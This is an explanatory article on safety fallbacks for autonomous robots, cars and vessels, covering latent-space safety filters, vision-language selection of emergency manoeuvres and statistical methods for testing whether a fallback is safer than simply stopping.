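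The third test used a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers recorded 20 successful and 20 failed runs in each of three conditions: ordinary throws, sudden forceful throws, and images delayed by ten steps (about two-thirds of a second). They then replayed all 120 recordings with each of four filters, for a total of 480 replays.

- **Ordinary throws.** All four filters rescued a significant number of the runs that would have failed.
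- **Forceful throws.** LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many, since a violent jerk is unfamiliar as well as badly predicted.
- **Old images.** The new filter rescued twice as many runs as its best rival. In a run that Cao and Bansal examine closely, UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold, because an old image can look perfectly ordinary.

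Each rescue rate comes from only 20 runs. The arm also repeated recorded movements instead of responding to its new position, so UNISafe had no chance to stall. The hardware results are good evidence that measured error catches problems that disagreement misses, but weaker evidence about which filter would let the arm get more work done.

Searching for the worst state raised the average decision time to about 40 ms, compared with 17 or 18 ms for the other filters. That fits within the 67 ms available at 15 steps a second, though these times were measured on a very fast graphics card. The motorway car would travel only 1 m in 40 ms.

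#### What the theorem covers

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their hardware settings, there is at least a 75% chance that this happens in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps in the run. For a ten-second run at 15 steps a second, the limit is 56% of the steps. With the simulated arm's settings, the limit is 0.30 + 17/T and holds with at least 95% probability. Both limits are very loose for a designer who wants the true state to lie inside the set almost always.

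Even perfect coverage would not make the machine safe, because the value function that scores the set comes from the same faulty world model. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and the filter can break this assumption by making the machine perform recoveries that the calibration runs did not include. Cao and Bansal state that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

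Being reactive is the more serious limit on a motorway, where the first surprise may be the back of a stationary lorry.

### Can a safety policy trained in a wrong model be trusted?

Cao and Bansal's correction changes when the safety policy takes over, but the policy still picks the action that looked best in the faulty model.

Sometimes starting the fallback earlier is enough. Suppose the motorway car's model has learned that the brakes slow it at 4 m/s², but a wet road allows only 2 m/s². With a half-second delay, the car needs about 169 m to stop from 25 m/s instead of 91 m. A filter that starts braking 78 m earlier makes up the difference, even though the policy doesn't account for wet roads. If the model is instead wrong about the shoulder, which is icy, pulling over earlier doesn't help because the car still ends up on ice.

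Seo and Bajcsy provide some direct evidence in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (October 2026). They simulated a robot arm that tilts one block so that a second slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness varied from run to run, and the robot could not observe them. They counted failures and measured how the safety score changed after each intervention. The table gives the results for one of their task controllers over 2,000 runs.

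| Filter | Success | Failure | Failure in runs with an intervention | Average change in safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | n/a | n/a |
| Ordinary latent filter | 45% | 54% | 82% | −0.12 |
| Worst case, no check for plausibility | 0% | 43% | 43% | +0.08 |
| Worst plausible case | 73% | 19% | 20% | +0.22 |

The ordinary filter's interventions did not change the failure rate, and on average they slightly worsened the machine's situation, as scored by the filter. The 82% figure partly reflects selection, because a filter that intervenes late acts mainly in runs that are already going wrong. With a second task controller, the same filter's interventions raised the score by 0.12, but 71% of the runs with an intervention still failed. The failure counts are more reliable than the score, which comes from a learned value function. They don't support the assumption that a learned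 safety policy makes things safer whenever it acts.

#### Training against the worst plausible outcome

The last row of the table is Seo and Bajcsy's own method, which changes the safety policy as well as the trigger. In their motivating example, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg neatly or flip it over, depending on how oily the spatula is, which the cameras cannot measure.

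During training, a second network shifts each of the world model's predictions towards the outcome with the lowest safety value, and the safety policy learns actions that work despite these shifts. Seo and Bajcsy call the shifts latent disturbances and limit them in two ways. The shifted prediction must stay close to the model's original prediction in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It must also lead to a latent state that resembles the training data. They calibrate both limits by conformal prediction.

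Without the resemblance check, the second network can generate impossible disasters, such as a block falling in a way no real block could. A policy trained against these disasters never completed the task (third row).

The size of the first limit matters just as much. Researchers tested the filter on a simulated car, where they could calculate which states were safe, and disturbed the car with random pushes on its position. With the calibrated limit, the filter called 2% of safe states unsafe and missed 7% of unsafe ones. With the limit doubled, it called 73% of safe states unsafe, and with the limit halved, it missed 27% of unsafe ones. A wrong limit increased errors less when the disturbance was a reversed steering command.

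The work also qualifies the earlier case for conditional value at risk (CVaR), which was easy to calculate for three states. In a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, a filter has to estimate CVaR from samples, which can miss the important bad outcomes or include implausible ones. With a filter based on the worst tenth of cases, the arm completed 39% of the block tasks using one controller and 13% using the other, fewer than it completed without a filter.

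On the real egg-serving robot, Seo and Bajcsy's method cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In simulation, they replayed 100 successful human-guided runs of the block task under 20 different physics settings. The filter's caution cut failures from 47% to 11% but barely changed successes, which went from 33% to 34%. The share of runs that ended in neither success nor failure rose from a fifth to more than half.

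Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that latent disturbances cannot produce an outcome that the world model never learned to represent. The policy can learn to handle both oily and dry spatulas if the training data contain both. But the worst case that the motorway car's model generates will be a wet road if its training data include no ice.

A learned safety policy therefore deserves limited trust, mostly for errors that acting earlier can fix and for variations its model was trained on. Where a simpler fallback exists, such as the in-lane stop, a designer can use the learned value only to trigger it, and engineers can verify the fallback separately. Zhong and colleagues' design similarly gives its world model a subordinate role. A robot arm leaning over a vase may have no such fallback, and then the learned policy could be the best option available.

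### Choosing by what a scene means

A latent filter learns about danger from examples of failure in one task. A vision-language model already associates smoke with fire and a warning triangle with a broken-down car, so in principle it can respond to hazards missing from the robot's training.

Running a large model on every image takes a lot of time and computing power, so AESOP (Sinha et al., 2024) starts with a fast monitor that compares a numerical summary of the present scene with summaries of past experience. If the monitor finds nothing similar, a slower language model assesses the situation and picks from a set of prepared fallbacks. FORTRESS (2025), by some of the same researchers, uses vision-language models to identify safe alternative goals, so the machine isn't limited to a fixed list.

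In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to a small harbour vessel in Norway. Their system, Semantic Lookout, follows a 2024 draft of the maritime code that the IMO has since adopted. Under the draft, a ship that enters its fallback state should notify the operator, a person must be able to take control at any moment, and the navigation system may not change the voyage plan without approval. The researchers therefore wanted a short manoeuvre, not necessarily a stop, that keeps the vessel safe until somebody takes over.

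After an alert, the system works as follows:

1. Software marks which parts of a single camera image are water.
2. It draws up to 15 short, straight paths ahead of the vessel that stay on the water and keep a margin from everything else. It numbers them, and zero means holding position.
3. The vision-language model looks at the numbered picture. It describes the hazard, explains why it matters and chooses a number.
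4. The vessel follows the chosen path at one knot, about 0.5 m/s. If the model gives no valid answer, the vessel holds position.
5. The operator can override it with a joystick throughout.

The model can't send the vessel into a quay that the software has recognised, because its options don't include such a path. It also can't choose to reverse or turn round, even when the safest water is behind the vessel.

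#### Forty harbour scenes

Christensen and colleagues tested 21 combinations of model and settings on 40 scenes, ten each showing a diver flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. The fires and signs were computer-made additions to real photographs. At least 11 people judged each scene, and an action counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them approved of it. The best selector was OpenAI's GPT-5 at a low-effort setting, with a majority vote over three answers. The table compares it with two rules that don't use the meaning of the scene.

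| Scenes | Best selector | Always hold position | Always take the path furthest to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Diver flag | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Person in the water | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Warning sign | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| All 40 | 68% | 45% | 50% |

The selector succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenes (68%), and holding position succeeded in 18. The 95% confidence intervals, 52–80% and 31–60%, overlap, but that alone does not rule out a real difference. A scene-by-scene comparison would be a sharper test because both were evaluated on the same images. However, the 68% is the best of 21 results on these scenes, so luck has probably inflated it. Eight of the 21 were no better than holding position. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason lowered its score to 58% and then 55%, which is hard to explain except as noise or a quirk of the scenes.

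A vessel that went to starboard for flags and swimmers, and held position for fires and signs, would also have satisfied people in 27 scenes. The comparison is unfair because this rule was chosen after seeing the answers, and the vessel would still need some way to tell which kind of scene it was in. But the model may be most useful for identifying the hazard, with the manoeuvre then taken from a tested table of responses.

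Other results support the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 out of 1 for describing the hazard, its implications and a sensible response, close to the top score of 0.87, although GPT-5 graded the descriptions and may have favoured models from the same company. But GPT-4.1's chosen paths were acceptable no more often than holding position in any of the four kinds of scene. Turning a good description into the right numbered path was evidently harder than producing the description.

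The models did worst on small cues. Nearly two-thirds of the descriptions of diver-flag scenes scored in the bottom quarter overall, compared with about 1% of the descriptions of fires. The models typically missed the flag or mistook it for an ordinary buoy.

All 21 settings used models from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since then, so the percentages and delays are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The gap between describing a scene and choosing a path is the finding most worth testing again.

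#### How much the manoeuvre buys

For the ten fire scenes, Christensen and colleagues simulated the vessel's position after it began to move. On average, it was 0.3 m closer to the fire than at the start after 10 s, 1.1 m further away after 30 s, and 3.5 m further away after 60 s. Results after 60 s ranged from 0.9 m closer to 19.5 m further away. Keeping the same course brought the vessel about 4 m closer, while holding position by definition left the distance unchanged. The simulation ignored drift and assumed that the fire did not spread.

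The selector also needed about 16 s to answer before the manoeuvre could begin. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on automated inland vessels suggesting that a remote operator may need more than 20 s to take over. If the operator is ready after 20 s, the manoeuvre has lasted only 4 s and covered about 2 m, which makes little difference. If taking over requires several minutes, as a survey about merchant ships suggests, the manoeuvre has time to help.

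The researchers also ran the system five times on the real vessel, with a diver flag on a buoy. It worked end to end, but they raised the alert by hand, and the slower model they had chosen took about 30 s. Several operators could not tell whether the vessel was already acting or only suggesting an action, which is dangerous in a fallback meant mainly to prepare for a human takeover.

An automatic alert would create another problem, because a vessel that interrupted its trip for every false alarm would make little progress. In a separate small test, a monitor adapted from AESOP flagged all ten artificial anomalies, but also about 4% of 100 ordinary images. At one image a second, that rate would mean more than two false alarms a minute, though they would come in clusters because neighbouring images are so alike.

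### What each approach can notice

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to distinguish three reasons a learned model may be unreliable on an input. The input may be outside the domain the system was built for, such as a Chinese sign seen by a car built for Europe. It may be inside the domain but nearly absent from the training data, such as a rare European sign. Or the training data may have included the sign, but the model failed to learn it because of how it was trained.

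Ensemble disagreement works best when data are missing, because the networks then tend to make different predictions. It is less reliable when all the networks have learned the same thing wrongly. Measured prediction error can reveal any of the three, but only once the mistake affects what the machine observes next. Latent disturbances prepare the policy for variations the model already represents, but they do not detect anything by themselves.

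The next table applies the three sources of warning to the motorway car. The first two rows are close to Cao and Bansal's tests, and the other two are reasoned guesses.

| Situation | Ensemble disagreement | Measured prediction error | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road is slippery | May stay low | Rises once the car brakes or steers | May recognise a wet road, but not how far the car will slide |
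| Images arrive two-thirds of a second late | May stay low | Rises while the scene is changing | Unlikely to tell from a single image |
| A smear on the camera hides a lorry on the shoulder | Low if the picture looks ordinary | Low until the car is very close | May notice the smear, but not the lorry |
| Flares mark a closed shoulder | High only if flares were rare in training | Low if the flares burn steadily | May recognise what flares mean |

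The smear is the hardest case, a common-cause failure that affects all three signals. Measured error has a further weakness because, in Cao and Bansal's design, the encoder receives the world model's prediction as well as the new images. If the images are poor, the inferred state could be biased towards that prediction, which would make the measured error too small. A radar unaffected by the spray would help this car more than any of the three signals.

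The approaches also differ in speed. Cao and Bansal's filter can check every step. A vision-language model that takes 16 s to answer would describe road the motorway car had already passed, because at 25 m/s the car travels 400 m in that time, twice the 200 m range of the forward sensors in the Keio study. The faster models on the harbour scenes answered in about 6 s, which would leave the car about 50 m of the 200 m view, less than half the distance it needs for a gentle stop on the shoulder.

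A vision-language model could be more useful to a car that has already stopped and is deciding whether to move. If one had checked the image from the Cruise robotaxi's left-hand camera before the car moved again, it might have recognised the woman's legs. But legs at the edge of an image are a small cue, and the harbour models were worst at small cues, so the car should not move just because the model finds nobody.

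## Testing whether the chosen fallback is safer than stopping

Most of the risk figures for the motorway car are invented, and a real designer's estimates would be uncertain too. Before trusting a fallback, the designer has to try it against the stop and count the harm each one does. The comparison has six steps:

1. Define the stop, including how the car brakes, how long it waits and how it gets away again.
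2. Collect states in which the trigger fires, including false alarms.
3. Run both actions from each state.
4. Score the harm to everyone affected.
5. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.
6. Monitor the fallback in service, and repeat the comparison when the results or the software change.

Amazon's drone engineers use a similar comparison. Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, simulated near-collisions between a drone and crewed aircraft and scored each avoidance policy P by its risk ratio:

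R(P) = C(P) / C(P₀)

C(P) is the number of encounters that end in a collision or an unsafe separation under policy P. C(P₀) is the number for the same encounters when the drone takes no avoiding action. For the motorway car, P₀ would be stopping.

A designer should count the harms a fallback prevents separately from the harms it causes, because the ratio combines them. Suppose stopping harms somebody in 40 of 1,000 cases and moving to the shoulder harms somebody in 20. The ratio is 0.5 whether moving to the shoulder prevents 20 harms and causes none, or prevents all 40 and causes 20 new ones. The new harms may have a common cause that an extra condition on the fallback could remove.

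### Defining the stop

A badly designed stop makes any alternative look good. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, tested the stop by fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault at a chosen moment. They picked out about 186,000 scenes of one vehicle following another from drone recordings of a straight urban street. In each scene, they ran the simulation mentioned earlier, in which a remotely driven vehicle loses its radio link and brakes to a standstill.

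They used two models of the driver behind. In one, the driver brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s² after a fixed reaction time. In the other, the driver continually adjusts the braking to the gap and the speeds. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a rear-end collision.

| Reaction time | Front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s²: constant / adjusting driver | Front vehicle brakes at 1.71 m/s²: constant / adjusting driver |
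|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8% / 9% | 1% / 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% / 47% | 6% / 7% |
| 2.0 s | 49% / 73% | 19% / 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% / 86% | 37% / 83% |

When the driver behind takes 2 s to react and then brakes at a constant rate, halving the front vehicle's braking cuts the collision rate from 49% to 19%. A fallback that is safer than the harder stop may therefore be less safe than the gentler one, so the designer should compare it with the safest stop the car can perform.

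The rates cover only rear-end collisions, and Brettin and colleagues warn that very gentle braking makes the vehicle more likely to hit something ahead. They also stress that the rates are not crash frequencies, because the simulation leaves out how often a link fails and how often another vehicle is following closely.

The test also has to continue after the car has stopped. In the earlier risk table, stopping in the lane added no risk before the car stopped, while moving to the shoulder added 0.002, so a simulation that ended at standstill would always favour the lane. The simulation needs to cover a realistic range of waiting times, including the long waits during a surge, and then the drive or tow away.

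### Collecting the trigger states

Designers who choose test states by hand tend to choose the ones they had in mind when they built the fallback. A better method is to inject faults at realistic rates while the simulated car drives normally, and save the full simulation state each time the monitor raises an alarm. The faults should include dirty lenses and late images as well as dead sensors.

Aviation has a well-developed way to generate such situations. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, describes encounter models that researchers fitted to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of a model draws the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, and another generates their movements. The models preserve links between variables, such as aircraft tending to fly faster at higher altitudes.

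On a motorway, rain that obscures the view of a car's cameras also lengthens the braking distance of the lorry behind it. A sampler that drew the weather and the braking distances independently would understate the danger of stopping in the rain.

#### False alarms

Suppose that, compared with the stop, moving to the shoulder saves 20 units of harm when the fault is real and costs 5 when the alarm is false. If a share p of alarms is real, moving is better on average when

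20p > 5(1 − p), or p > 0.2

More than one in five alarms must be real. A test using only real faults would show a saving of 20 units no matter how poor the monitor was.

Real faults are rare, so the share of alarms that are real can easily be too low for moving to be better than stopping. If the monitor catches one real fault per 1,000 hours and raises one false alarm per 100 hours, only about 9% of its alarms are real, and moving does 2.7 units more harm per alarm than stopping. Cutting false alarms to one per 300 hours raises the share to 23%, and moving becomes the better choice even though the fallback is the same. The comparison is therefore valid only for the monitor settings used in the test.

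The condition is easier to meet with the earlier figures for the motorway car. Suppose remote staff can clear a false alarm in one minute, while a real fault means a ten-minute wait. Moving to the shoulder then raises the risk by 0.0011 on a false alarm and lowers it by 0.007 on a real fault, so it is safer on average if more than 14% of alarms are real.

#### Rare crashes

Ordinary sampling wastes most of its runs on uneventful cases. The aviation review notes that if a near-collision has a probability of one in a billion, engineers have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate it. Importance sampling avoids this by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then giving each run a smaller weight:

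weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the simulation

Suppose one approaching driver in 20,000 is looking at a phone, and six in ten such drivers hit a car stopped in the lane. Ordinary sampling would produce about one crash per 33,000 approaches. If the designer makes half the simulated drivers distracted, 1,000 runs produce about 300 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 1/20,000 ÷ 1/2, or 1/10,000, so the estimated crash rate is 300 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00003, which is the same one in 33,000 but takes far fewer runs to estimate.

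In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) simulated drivers who cut in too close ahead of an automated car. They estimated that 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging events as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving.

Engineers can also sample the agent's own mistakes. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) started with a model of realistic perception errors and used ten rounds of 100 simulations to learn which errors led to a crash. According to the paper, making the car miss obstacles half the time would also produce more crashes, but those crashes might be very unlikely in practice.

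Importance sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed, but the designer still has to know how often each danger really occurs. If the designer assumes that one driver in 20,000 is distracted and the real figure is one in 5,000, the estimated harm from distracted drivers will be four times too low. The designer also has to oversample the dangers of both actions. A simulation with many distracted drivers and few obstacles on the shoulder would measure the harm of stopping precisely but could miss most of the harm of moving.

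### Why driving records mislead

A fleet's records show only what happened after the action each car took, so they are a limited test of whether another action would have been safer. California's stoppage data, for example, don't show what would have happened if the same cars had moved.

Comparing the cars that stopped in their lane with those that reached the shoulder doesn't solve this, because the two groups faced different conditions. Suppose there are 1,000 alarms in easy conditions and 1,000 in hard ones. Either action harms somebody in 1% of the easy cases and 5% of the hard ones. The cars reach the shoulder in 90% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones.

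| Action | Easy cases | Hard cases | Harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the shoulder | 900 | 100 | 9 + 5 = 14 | 1.4% |
| Stop in lane | 100 | 900 | 1 + 45 = 46 | 4.6% |

The shoulder appears three times as safe, even though the choice made no difference in any of these conditions. Engineers can correct for recorded conditions such as rain, but not for those the sensors missed.

#### Replaying real events

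Counterfactual replay tests the action a car didn't take by reconstructing a real event in a simulator and changing the car's decision. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) recreates crashes up to a chosen moment, then simulates what follows when an automated car is present or acts differently. For the Cruise crash, the alternative would be to stay put after the impact.

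In that method the other vehicle follows a predetermined path, which can make a comparison of fallbacks misleading. For example, if a real lorry swerved left to avoid a car that had stopped in its lane, it would still swerve in a replay where the car moves to the shoulder, although it no longer has a reason to, and might hit somebody in the next lane. The designer can take the starting state from the record, but the other drivers then have to react to the car.

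Suitable events are also scarce. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) points out that most public driving logs contain only safe driving. Researchers have built simulations from written crash reports instead, but the paper says it is unclear whether the simulations are realistic enough to support a safety claim.

A fleet operator could get better evidence from its own ladder. If the car moves to the shoulder only when the expected wait exceeds 2.2 minutes, cars with expected waits of 2.1 and 2.3 minutes face similar conditions but act differently. Comparing their outcomes is reasonably fair and shows whether the threshold is in the right place. The operator would need a great many events, though, and would learn little about one-hour waits.

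### A simulator separate from the agent's world model

Running both actions from the same state requires a simulator that is separate from the world model the car uses to choose. In the earlier wet-road example, the model predicts that the car will stop within 91 m, but the car needs about 169 m. In a simulator built from that model, the car would stop within 91 m and pass the test. More runs would repeat the mistake, much as Cao and Bansal's networks gave the same wrong speed.

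The simulator should record where everything really is but give the car only simulated sensor data, including the fault. The car chooses from those data, while the designer scores the harm from the true positions. Callari and colleagues' results suggest why realistic sensor errors matter. A drone's cameras measure direction much more accurately than distance. Their better policy allows for this, and it substantially outperformed steering directly away from the other aircraft's predicted position. A simulation with perfect tracking would probably have missed much of that advantage.

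A different team should build or at least check the simulator, using data that was not used to build the car's model. Hodge and colleagues likewise call for independent testers and a data set kept out of training when testing learned components.

An independent simulator can still be wrong, so engineers have to check it against real-world data. According to the aviation review, the developers of the ACAS Xa collision avoidance system flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests and used the data to correct and validate their simulation tools. The aircraft had to stay safely apart, so the flights could test the simulator's other predictions but not its simulated crashes. A car maker could similarly measure braking and camera performance in road spray on a test track.

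*Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) combines both kinds of evidence by using simulation results as a starting estimate and updating it with physical tests. Suppose a fallback prevents half of all collisions in simulation, and engineers give that result the weight of 40 physical tests. If the fallback then prevents 6 of 20 collisions on the track, the combined estimate is (20 + 6) ÷ (40 + 20), or about 43%. The weight of 40 is a judgement, so a designer should check whether a lower one would change the decision.

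Track tests can't show how drivers on a motorway will react, so the designer should use several driver models. In the connection-loss study, with a reaction time of 2.5 s, halving the braking cut the collision rate from 65% to 37% with one driver model but only from 86% to 83% with the other. If the safer action differs between driver models, the designer needs better data on drivers before claiming that one action is safer.

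### Scoring the harm

As in the earlier risk estimates, the score has to include harm to people who have no contact with the car, which a simulation that counts only collisions would miss. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) analyses public records of such harms, including difficulties of access for passengers and pedestrians.

Someone has to decide how much weight to give each harm, such as a delayed ambulance or a broken arm, and should do so before the first run. Otherwise the designer can adjust the weights until the preferred fallback wins. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Under it, when a risk to life is unavoidable, the driving system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put the lives of those inside the vehicle above the lives of those outside. A scoring scheme that did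 either would reward a fallback the vehicle is not allowed to use.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose stopping harms somebody in 4% of cases and the fallback does so in 2%. If the designer tests each action on a separate sample of states, the number of runs needed for each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 4% and 2%, n is about 1,140, or 2,280 runs in all.

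Running both actions from the same states usually needs fewer runs. The designer starts each pair with the same hidden fault, the same traffic and the same distracted driver. Only the pairs with different outcomes then reveal which action is safer. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the stop does harm, and c the share in which only the fallback does. The number of pairs needed is about

n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

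If b is 2.5% and c is 0.5%, this gives about 590 pairs, or 1,180 runs. If both actions do harm in another 1.5% of pairs, the harm rates are still 4% for stopping and 2% for the fallback. The designer would see, on average, about 15 pairs in which only stopping did harm and three in which only the fallback did. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, compares these two counts.

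Pairing reduces the number of trials needed only if the two actions tend to fail in the same states. If their failures were unrelated, the designer would still need about 1,140 pairs.

Rarer harms require many more runs. With the earlier ten-minute wait, stopping in the lane carried a 1.0% risk and moving to the shoulder carried a 0.3% risk. Detecting that difference takes about 2,070 separate runs per action. If both risks were ten times lower, it would take about 20,800.

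If 3,000 independent runs produce no harm, the designer can say with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below about 0.1%, because a rate of 0.1% would produce no harm in 3,000 runs about 5% of the time. The fallback could still cause harm in 0.05% of alarms, a risk that a large fleet could not ignore.

The runs also have to be independent. In the connection-loss study, 63 scenes ended in a collision even when the driver behind reacted instantly, but all 63 involved the same two vehicles. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring frames are correlated. If 3,000 harmless runs consisted of 100 near-identical moments from each of 30 encounters, they would provide little more evidence than 30 independent runs, and the upper bound would be about 10% instead of 0.1%.

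When harms differ in severity, the designer compares average scores instead of counting harms. The designer then needs about 7.84 × (σ/δ)² pairs, where δ is the smallest average difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores. If δ is 1 point and σ is 10, that is 784 pairs. A few deaths can make σ very large, so the designer should estimate it from a pilot test and not from the mild cases alone.

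A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that two actions are equally safe. Zhong and colleagues, for example, could not distinguish a three-point gain in success rate from chance. With separate samples, they would have needed about 4,200 attempts per version to reliably detect a real difference of that size. They recommend a paired test with matched starting states instead.

### Measures that stand in for harm

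Because harm is rare, researchers often measure something more common instead. This is useful only if we know how the measure relates to harm. In aviation, a near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The review cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events is a real collision. Researchers rarely provide such an estimate for the measures they use for fallbacks.

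**Time-to-collision** works best for judging the manoeuvre itself. In the crash-replay study, a scenario counts as risk-free if the study's version of the measure stays above 2 s. A lorry approaching a stopped car at 25 m/s from 60 m away has a time-to-collision of 2.4 s, so the scene still counts as risk-free at that moment, even if the lorry driver is asleep and will hit the car. The measure also leaves out blocked ambulances and the traffic passing a car on the shoulder. That traffic is in another lane, but one of the drivers may drift across.

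How much moving away helps depends on how far the danger reaches. Semantic Lookout moved the harbour vessel 3.5 m farther from a fire in a minute. That would help somebody at the edge of the heat but not somebody in the middle of a smoke cloud. On a motorway, moving 3 m sideways onto the shoulder may reduce the risk more than driving another 500 m along the lane.

Asking people to approve fallback actions can screen out absurd ones, and people's views are needed to weight different harms. But people who approve an action from a picture have not seen its consequences, and they may share the designer's assumptions. Brettin and colleagues observe that many developers and regulators of remote driving assume an emergency stop in a city generally poses no unreasonable risk. These experts would probably have approved the stops that led to many collisions in simulation.

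How often a car uses its fallback is hard to interpret without the harm rate, because a low figure may mean that the car is driving well or that its monitor is missing faults. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, a robot that chose at random among the actions its safety checks allowed collided in 7% of attempts, compared with 9% for a robot that ranked its actions sensibly but had no checks. The random robot used a fallback in 12% of attempts and completed only 31% of its tasks. The frequency is most useful as a multiplier in the earlier estimate of risk per hour of driving.

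Before relying on a substitute measure such as time-to-collision, a designer can check it against full harm scores from a smaller set of runs. If the action with the better time-to-collision also does less harm in nearly all of those runs, the measure may be good enough for comparing small design changes. The designer would need to check it again for a new type of fallback.

### What the standards test

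ISO's standard lists two performance tests for a minimal risk manoeuvre. One checks the basic function, and the other whether a person can take over. Since the standard covers only the straight stop and the in-lane stop, these tests cannot show whether either stop is safer than moving to the shoulder. They also leave out false alarms, because the standard does not cover the decision to start the manoeuvre.

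The 2022 text of the European Commission's regulation, since amended, requires a vehicle to stop "in the safest possible place", considering the traffic and the road, and to aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless it has a severe failure. It defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar service. This comparison is a sensible standard for the vehicle as a whole, but a car could meet it with a fallback that does more harm than a simple stop, if it uses that fallback rarely enough.

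The UN rules rely mainly on the maker's safety case and on monitoring in service, but makers must also ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). This should discourage makers from using unvalidated simulators, though a credible simulator can still share assumptions with the car's software.

National rules on remote driving leave similar gaps. Germany requires a system for minimal risk manoeuvres that is separate from automatic emergency braking, but Brettin and colleagues note that the regulation does not specify what that system must be able to do. The UK Law Commission recognised that a remotely driven vehicle that stops in its lane might be hit from behind, and left it to developers to show that their system is safe enough.

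None of these provisions requires comparing the fallback with stopping from the same starting states. Such a comparison would fit well in a safety case under the UN rules, where the maker already has to defend its choice of fallback, but including it would be voluntary.

### Monitoring the fallback in service

Once cars are on the road, the operator can check whether the fallback does as little harm as the test predicted. If the test predicted harm in 2% of cases, 200 real uses should result in about four cases of harm. If that rate is correct, the chance of ten or more is less than 1%, so the operator should then suspend or restrict the fallback while engineers investigate.

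Each record should include whether the alarm was real, what the car did, how long it waited and what happened to the people around it. The European rules require the vehicle to log when it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, when it reaches its minimal risk condition and any collision it detects. These entries show how long the manoeuvre took but not whether it delayed an ambulance. GlobalAutoRegs lists an amendment to the UN's global technical regulation that would require images from seven seconds before a recorded event to seven seconds after it. The images should help investigators examine the manoeuvre, but they would cover very little of a ten-minute wait. Near misses should have their own entry, particularly given the reporting gap SAE identified.

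Aviation again offers a fuller model. When a collision avoidance system instructs a pilot to climb or descend, it also broadcasts the instruction. A monitoring programme collects these broadcasts with surveillance data on nearby aircraft, so analysts can see how an instruction affected other traffic. Trials in ordinary service are also useful. Pilots flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months before it was approved, and these flights showed that its alerts and tracking needed changes.

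Service data cannot show directly that the fallback was safer than stopping, because each car takes only one action. Engineers should use the data to correct the simulator's waiting times, driver reactions and share of false alarms, then run the comparison again. They should also repeat it after a software update that changes the monitor or the fallback. Repeatedly tuning a design on the same states gradually fits it to those states, so the final comparison should use new ones.

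### When to go back to the stop

The designer should write down in advance which results would rule out the fallback. The clearest is a paired test in which the fallback does significantly more total harm than stopping. The designer should also reject the fallback if too few alarms are real and nobody can improve the monitor, or if the fallback's advantage disappears under an equally plausible driver model or waiting time. An advantage that appears only in a simulator sharing the car's world model should not count.

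An unclear result is harder to act on. Suppose 590 pairs include 12 in which only the stop did harm and eight in which only the fallback did. The estimated advantage of the fallback is 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 points worse to 2.2 points better. For a slow urban shuttle, the designer should probably choose the stop, because it needs less information and can go wrong in fewer ways. On a motorway, wrongly choosing the stop could do a lot of harm, so there is a strong reason to run more pairs before deciding.

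Sometimes the designer needs to restore stopping as the fallback only in certain conditions. If most of the harm from moving to the shoulder occurs near roadworks, the car can stop in its lane there and move to the shoulder elsewhere. But a designer who searches through 20 conditions, testing each at the 5% level, should expect about one to look harmful by chance. The new rule therefore has to pass its own test on states that weren't used to find it.

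A low average harm can also hide a severe new danger. If the fallback prevents 15 minor collisions but causes three deaths, counting each as one harm makes it look much safer than stopping. Weighting harms by severity should prevent this mistake, but the designer should still examine every case in which the fallback did serious harm and stopping would have done none. If the car can detect what those cases have in common, the designer may be able to prevent them by restricting when the car uses the fallback. Otherwise, the car should stop if the harm in those cases outweighs the harm the fallback prevents.
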